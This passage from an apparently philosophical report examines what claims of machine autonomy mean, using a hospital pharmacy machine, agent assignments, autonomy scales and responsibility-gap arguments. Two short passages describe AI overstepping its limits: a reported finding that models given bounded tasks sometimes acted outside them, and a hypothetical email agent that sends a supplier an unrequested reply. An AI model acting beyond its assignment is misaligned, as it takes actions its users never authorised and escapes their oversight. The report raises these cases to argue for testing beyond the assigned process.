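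Someone also has to keep these decisions up to date. Suppose medical experts lower the recommended maximum dose of a drug. Until someone changes the limit in the machine's software, the machine will keep filling prescriptions up to the old maximum, without help and without breaking its programmed rules. A manager who takes "fully autonomous" to mean that nobody has to think about prescriptions could easily miss the need for this update.

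Some machines choose among processes. Sifakis describes agents that select whichever goal best suits the situation, but only from a list that designers drew up in advance. The list includes conditions the agent must never violate and aims it should pursue as well as it can, such as a good balance between performance and resource use. Lundgren and Wood's definition also has a person set the broader goal. A vacuum cleaner with a dirt sensor might clean the hall before the kitchen, but its owner decided that the floors should be clean, and its designers decided how much dirt should trigger cleaning.

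Choosing can itself be a process, and a machine could be fully autonomous in that too. A program might review the pharmacy's stock every evening and order more drugs without anyone's approval. The manager could then make a second claim, which would need its own list of steps and its own test. Someone would still have set the program's goal, perhaps never to run out of a common drug. However many such claims are true, they don't show that the machine sets its own ends, as self-government requires, or that it never could.

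### What the scope does not prevent

The scope of a claim describes the work that people assigned and tested, but it does not confine the machine to that work. A vacuum cleaner that is fully autonomous in cleaning the kitchen may still go into the hall and fall down the stairs if someone leaves the door open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that AI models given a bounded task sometimes acted outside it.

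A closed door, a missing arm, or an account without permission to spend money confines a machine. Engineers can also design a self-driving system that will not start outside its intended conditions. Someone has to check each of these safeguards separately, because a machine can pass a test of full autonomy without any of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent's efficacy, meaning what it can affect, separately from its autonomy. An agent ranks higher the more it can change its surroundings, and higher for acting directly on the physical world than for acting through people or inside a simulation. On their scale from 0 to 5, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is at 1 and a Waymo car is at 4. They add that an AI model's efficacy can vary greatly with the tools people connect to it.

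Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize her email and gives it an account that can also send messages. The agent writes an excellent summary without help, but also sends a supplier a reply that nobody requested. The claim that it summarized the email autonomously is still true. A tester who checked only the summary and a log of human interventions would find nothing wrong. Testers should therefore also record anything a machine does outside the process.

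A narrow scope also isn't evidence that a machine can't do more. The pharmacy machine's operating conditions exclude liquids, perhaps because it would spill them or because nobody has tested it with them.

### Agents with open-ended assignments

A claim that a machine is autonomous in a process requires the process to have a boundary, and the work of a general-purpose AI agent may not have one. Users don't give these agents a list of steps, and may ask for something as vague as "help my business grow". Lassiter and Bent quote Anthropic's description of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity is for agents that can generate their own goals and interpret underspecified objectives. If an agent decides both what to do and when it has done enough, it is hard to name the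 process in which it is supposed to be autonomous.

Agents' freedom to choose their own steps is not a serious problem, because a process must have steps but nobody has to list them in advance. A driverless taxi picks its own route, but an observer can record afterwards who did what between the pickup and the destination. An agent's log can provide the same record. Comparing agents by their share of steps becomes nearly useless, since one may do in ten steps what another does in two hundred, but the observer can still tell whether anyone helped.

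Open-ended assignments are harder to deal with, but many have a boundary because the user asks for a definite result. "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" begins a process that ends with a ticket, whatever steps the agent takes. Even a job with no natural end can have a boundary in time. A thermostat never finishes holding a room at 20 °C, but its owner can claim that it held that temperature without help from October to April.

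However, an assignment can't set a clear boundary if the person who gives it doesn't know how far it extends. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent might do in response.

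Follow-up messages can also make it unclear where a process ends. Suppose a user sends an agent ten messages before she gets the report she wanted. The last nine are interventions if the process is writing that report, but if each message is a new assignment, the agent has completed ten processes without any intervention. A company that counted the second way could call almost any chatbot fully autonomous. To prevent this, the user should state the result she wants before the work begins and count everything she adds to reach it as intervention.

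One test is whether two people who read the assignment beforehand would later agree on whether the agent had finished. They probably would for "cut the electricity bill by 10% by June", but not for "make the office run better". The manager could make the second assignment bounded by saying what would count as better.

The objection may also confuse autonomy with generality. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. They treat autonomy separately and say that its levels are "unlocked, but not determined by" progress in capability. Designers can leave more of the work to a more capable system, but they may decide not to. They might even build an artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and choose not to let it work autonomously.

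Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality more finely. Above a level 0 for systems that can't perform a task in any domain, they have five levels:

1. The agent masters one specific task, such as a single game.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works in several domains that require different mental abilities.
4. It works in most domains of human mental work.
5. It can do all human mental work.

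They rate four systems for both autonomy and generality.

| System | Autonomy (0 to 5) | Generality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as a web browser | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, while AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ only in generality. These are judgments about four older systems, not measurements. The two columns also aren't entirely independent, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale partly counts tasks. The generality scale has the same weakness as shares of steps, since whether an agent works in "most domains" depends on how someone divides human work into domains. Morris and colleagues leave open what proportion of tasks a system would have to pass to count as general.

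Antsaklis's formula mixes autonomy with generality, since a general agent gets a higher level simply for achieving more goals. A reader interested only in independence can use his measure of intervention by itself.

A more general system might even be less independent. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs, and they expect even a "fully autonomous" agent to know when to consult people. By the process definition, an agent that asks a person about an ambiguous contract and uses the answer has had help, whereas a cruder program that guessed would have worked unaided, though perhaps with a worse result.

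The difference between autonomy and generality doesn't answer the objection that a single assignment may have no end, because generality concerns how many processes a machine can carry out. A narrow program can have an assignment with no end, such as trading shares to make as much money as possible, while a general agent can have one that ends, such as booking a flight.

For some assignments, nobody can say what would count as finishing. The process definition doesn't apply to them, and it is better to admit this than to invent a boundary. This is a serious limitation, because the agents given such assignments may be the ones people most want to understand. An agent that looks after a company's interests for ten years could matter far more than a pharmacy machine. But calling that agent "fully autonomous" would tell us little, because there would be no agreed result to check and no point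 at which to stop counting interventions.

People can still make claims about parts of what such an agent does. The company might report that the agent paid 212 invoices in March, 209 of them without help. That claim is useful and an auditor could check it, but it isn't evidence that the agent can look after the company unaided.

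## What a degree of autonomy implies about responsibility

A hospital's new pharmacy machine gives a patient 100-milligram tablets instead of 10-milligram ones, and he ends up in intensive care. According to the log, nobody intervened between the arrival of the prescription and the opening of the hatch. The lack of intervention doesn't imply that the machine is to blame, as his family might conclude, or that no person is, as the hospital might.

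People often make their worst mistakes before the log begins, when they write the software, fill the shelves or decide that nobody needs to check the packages. If a technician put the 100-milligram tablets on the wrong shelf that afternoon, the technician made the mistake, even though the machine performed every step in the log by itself.

### Why working alone doesn't make a machine responsible

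In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller distinguishes the technical notion of autonomy from a stronger one, close to self-government, that philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility and personhood. He writes that responsibility implies autonomy "but not inversely", so a system can have some degree of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

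His conclusion is right, but his reasoning is a little hasty. Even if every self-governing agent were responsible for its actions, a vacuum cleaner that works alone would not be, because working alone isn't self-government.

We can't tell from a system's degree of autonomy which people are to blame. Müller points out that we already divide responsibility for driving. The maker answers for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. A 2017 report from the German transport ministry, which Müller quotes, assigns the driver's share for a self-driving car to the manufacturers and operators of the technology and to the bodies that make decisions about infrastructure, policy and law. Other philosophers have argued that some of the driver's share may fall to nobody.

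### The responsibility-gap argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias explains this by arguing that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. An operating manual gives the operator that control by describing what the machine will do.

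Matthias then imagines an elevator that learns. It adjusts its own settings to the traffic in an office tower, and it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the settings had changed since the elevator left the factory. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

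In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war, imagining an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it has learned since. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

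The common argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. Nobody controlled the outcome during the process, because the machine performed every step without help.
3. Nobody controlled it beforehand, because the machine's makers and users couldn't predict what it would do.
4. The machine can't deserve blame.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the outcome.

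The degree of autonomy is relevant only to whether someone had control during the process. Whether anyone had control beforehand depends on the machine's learning and unpredictability. How much control someone must have to be blamed, and whether a machine could ever deserve blame, are philosophical questions that testing a pharmacy machine would not answer.

Matthias attributes the responsibility gap to rules that change while the machine is operating. He thinks independence makes the problem worse, because a program that works out of its maker's sight may go wrong long before anyone notices, and some machines are too fast for a person to supervise.

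Sparrow argues that the commander is relieved of responsibility because the machine really chooses its own targets, though he admits that the nature of this choice has to remain "somewhat mysterious". He says that weapons which merely act without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He doesn't rest his case on unpredictability alone either, because a commander who fires artillery remains responsible when a shell lands off target.

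Sparrow's position is hard to hold because the more a machine's choices are its own, the more it looks like something that could deserve blame. He replies that there is a middle ground, and compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but don't understand those decisions well enough to be fully responsible for them. The comparison shows that a middle ground is possible. It also suggests a limit to the responsibility gap, since we blame the adults who send children to fight, even when nobody ordered a particular killing.

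### Full autonomy without a gap

A machine can be fully autonomous in a process without leaving a responsibility gap. For example, a pharmacy machine that follows written rules and never learns might fill 3,000 prescriptions without human intervention, then give a child an adult dose because the programmer forgot to include the patient's age in the rule. Anyone who read the rule could have predicted the result. Matthias agrees that the programmer is always responsible for errors in a conventional program, because she can inspect and correct every line.

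A machine has to be predictable as well as fixed for this to work. Many programs now contain neural networks, which store what they have learned as large sets of numbers. If engineers stop a network from learning before they install it, it may always give the same output for the same input, but nobody can predict that output by inspecting the numbers. A fixed network that reads handwritten prescriptions might misread one doctor's sevens, and the pharmacy could discover the error only by testing the network on that doctor's sevens or by giving a patient the wrong dose.

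Sometimes nobody is to blame even when a machine has almost no autonomy. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost.

Keeping a person in the process doesn't reliably settle who is responsible. Sparrow describes research on fighter aircraft in which a computer interprets the radar data and shows the pilot each object as an icon marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong, it's not obvious that the decision is his fault. A pharmacist who approves packages because a learning program has marked them safe is in a similar position. Her approval lowers the machine's degree of autonomy, but it may give her little real control over the result.

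People can foresee a risk without foreseeing each accident, so I would qualify the claim that nobody controls an unpredictable machine. Matthias considers statistics such as 97% of elevators performing close to their best, but dismisses them as no help with responsibility because they don't rule out errors.

He is right that it doesn't put anyone at fault for a particular delay. But someone who knows the failure rate and installs the elevators without a manual override has chosen that risk. A driver who speeds past a school can likewise be to blame without knowing which child might step out.

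That leaves cases where everyone took reasonable care and something still went wrong. Müller observes that we don't assume someone is responsible for every event, and suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute risk. If so, the useful questions are who is exposed to the danger, who benefits and who makes the decisions.

### Separate scales for help and predictability

In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) grade automation and "technical autonomy" separately. Their "automation" is close to this report's "degree of autonomy", while their "technical autonomy" concerns how far people can trace and predict what the machine does.

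| Level | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine suggests options and a person decides. | The same input always gives the same output, and people can trace every step. |
| 2 | It acts if a person approves. | The output is still fixed, but people can't trace every step. |
| 3 | It acts unless a person vetoes. | The same input can give different outputs. |
| 4 | It acts and then informs a person. | It also learns from experience. |
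| 5 | It acts without informing anyone. | It also takes in new data from outside, for example from other systems. |

Their example is a self-driving car that needs no human intervention but always responds to the same information in the same way. It is at Level 5 for automation, although its operation is fully determined. Another car might drive itself equally well while learning from its trips and exchanging data with other cars. A single scale would rank both cars the same, even though an accident involving the car that learns would be much harder to explain.

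Simmler and Frischknecht think each scale calls for different safeguards. More automation leaves people with less control, so they need to take more precautions or risk liability. More technical autonomy makes a machine harder to understand, so people need to monitor it more closely. In the pharmacy, then, a machine with fixed, readable rules needs thorough testing before it works alone, while one that keeps learning needs repeated testing even if a pharmacist approves every package.

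The technical autonomy scale misclassifies some machines. A machine that chooses at random between two identical bottles, using a rule anyone can read, gives varying outputs but is perfectly traceable, so it fits none of the five levels. Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that they have simplified, and they leave the question of how the levels affect legal responsibility to later research.

The top step on the automation scale changes only whether the machine reports what it did, but that can affect who is to blame. A pharmacist who learns that the machine has released the wrong tablets can telephone the patient, and if she chooses not to, she is partly to blame for any harm that follows.

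### Whom people blame

People may blame a machine whether or not it deserves blame. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, proposes that they do so more readily as its "autonomous power" increases, meaning "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" it can perform on its own. In his view, a landmine is fully autonomous but has little autonomous power, because it can only explode when triggered. Nobody is tempted to call it guilty. A robot soldier that could carry out an order such as "secure that hill" would have far more autonomous power, and Hellström expects people to start treating it as partly responsible.

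He cites two experiments. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes in two stories, one in which it gave patients too much radiation and one in which it rejected qualified job applicants. In 2006 Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more for errors when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a person for confirmation during part of the job.

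The delivery experiment supports a slightly different claim from Hellström's. It varied the degree of autonomy, by changing whether a person confirmed a decision, but did not vary how many kinds of action the robot could perform. To test autonomous power, researchers would have to compare a simple machine with a versatile one that needed equally little help. Hellström also reports evidence that people blame robots less when the robots explain their behavior, and that people working with a robot keep more responsibility for their own work when the robot looks less human.

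Hellström warns that being inclined to hold a machine responsible doesn't justify doing so. He wants designers to study this tendency so that they can counteract it where it is unwanted. A hospital has an interest in letting a patient's family blame the machine, and a talkative robot with a friendly face might make that easier without changing who made the mistake.

He is less cautious about robots that learn from praise and blame. If punishing such a robot changed its behavior, he suggests, punishment might make sense, and the robot might even meet Aristotle's requirement that a responsible agent be worthy of praise or blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also considers the objection that nobody would be a fit subject of punishment. But a penalty that improves behavior isn't necessarily deserved. Engineers already use numerical penalties to adjust programs without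 thinking of the programs as guilty.

### Responsibility as something people arrange

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman emphasize the people around the machine. According to Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, they distinguish three ways a machine might count as an agent. It can help cause an outcome, perform a task on someone's behalf, as trading software does for an investor, or be autonomous. Like Müller, they separate the engineering sense of autonomy from the moral one, which requires the capacity to choose freely how to act. Only moral autonomy makes an agent responsible, and they attribute it only to human beings.

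One example is a traffic light that does the same job as a police officer directing traffic, but the two differ in moral responsibility. If the officer waves a car into a pedestrian, we can ask her why and blame her if she has no good answer. If the light sticks on green, we look for the person who designed it or failed to repair it.

Tollon objects that the moral sense of autonomy brings in the dispute about free will. The objection is fair when the question is whether machines could ever be moral agents. It matters less to a hospital, which can work out who should have checked the dose without settling whether anyone has free will.

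Noorman and Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, add that people often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box, although the people involved "make" it. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014) argues that how far people are responsible for a robot's behavior results from continuing negotiations among them about what the technology should do and how to interpret and assign responsibility.

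This usefully corrects the idea that a gap simply appears once a machine becomes independent enough. The manufacturer, the hospital and perhaps a regulator have to agree on whether the pharmacy keeps its final check, and they can agree at the same time on who will answer for mistakes. But a manufacturer with good lawyers might persuade the hospital to sign a contract that makes the night porter responsible for every wrong package. The porter would then have to answer for the mistakes, but he wouldn't deserve blame, because he couldn't have prevented them.

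Several replies to Sparrow also rely on arrangements made in advance. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to accept responsibility for a machine's actions in return for the prestige of the office.

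Consent removes some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, since people would know beforehand that they would be responsible. It works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Matthias notes that calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain herself, or that she is a proper target of resentment, censure or praise. A person can promise in advance to give an explanation and pay compensation, but it is much harder to see how she could promise to deserve punishment for a war crime she neither ordered nor foresaw.

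### A wrong prescription with no pharmacist involved

Defining the process before the machine starts work makes these arrangements easier, because it produces a list of decisions and steps to which people can attach names. In the pharmacy where the patient received 100 milligrams instead of 10, the list might look like this:

| Decision or work | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Running the process from arrival to release without a pharmacist | Hospital manager |
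| Approving the operating conditions, including handwritten prescriptions | Chief pharmacist |
| Supplying the correct dose limits for step 3 | Chief pharmacist |
| Putting the right tablets on each shelf before the process starts | Technician |
| The machine's performance of all ten steps | Manufacturer |

The investigators can use the list to decide whom to ask, but who is to blame for the patient's injury depends on what went wrong.

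If the technician filled the wrong shelf, he is responsible for that. The manufacturer may also be responsible, because the machine was supposed to compare the package with the prescription at step 9 and missed the error. Holding one party responsible doesn't rule out holding the other responsible too. Hellström makes the same point about armies, where giving a task to a subordinate doesn't necessarily release the superior from responsibility.

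The cause might instead be a misread prescription. Suppose the manual gives an error rate of about one in 2,000 handwritten doses, and the pharmacy receives 40 handwritten prescriptions a day. The pharmacy should expect a misreading about every 50 days. Nobody could have predicted which patient would be affected, but the chief pharmacist approved handwritten prescriptions and the manager removed the check that might have caught the mistake. By Matthias's usual rule, the hospital is responsible for the result because the machine worked as specified. If the true rate is one in 200, or one misreading every five days, the machine did not work as specified, and the manufacturer has to explain why its manual was wrong.

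The hardest case is a machine that keeps learning in the pharmacy. After months of accurate work, it starts to read one doctor's "10" as "100". The investigators should first ask who allowed it to keep learning, whether that person knew the risk, and whether anyone retested it as it changed. The hospital could not have taken precautions if the manufacturer never mentioned that the machine would keep learning, but it has no excuse if it knew and skipped the monthly tests to save money.

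But if the manufacturer disclosed everything, the hospital repeated the tests on schedule, and the error appeared the day after the machine passed a test, then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as Matthias and Sparrow argue. The manager still owes the patient an explanation, because she agreed to answer for running the process without a pharmacist, and the hospital can compensate him without first proving that anyone was at fault. She also has to decide whether the machine should fill another prescription before someone finds out what it learned.

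Restoring the pharmacist's check might be the right decision, but only if she has the time and information to catch such an error. If she has four seconds per package and sees only the machine's reading of the dose, she will approve 100 milligrams too. The patient would then be no safer, even though the hospital could name a person responsible for step 9.
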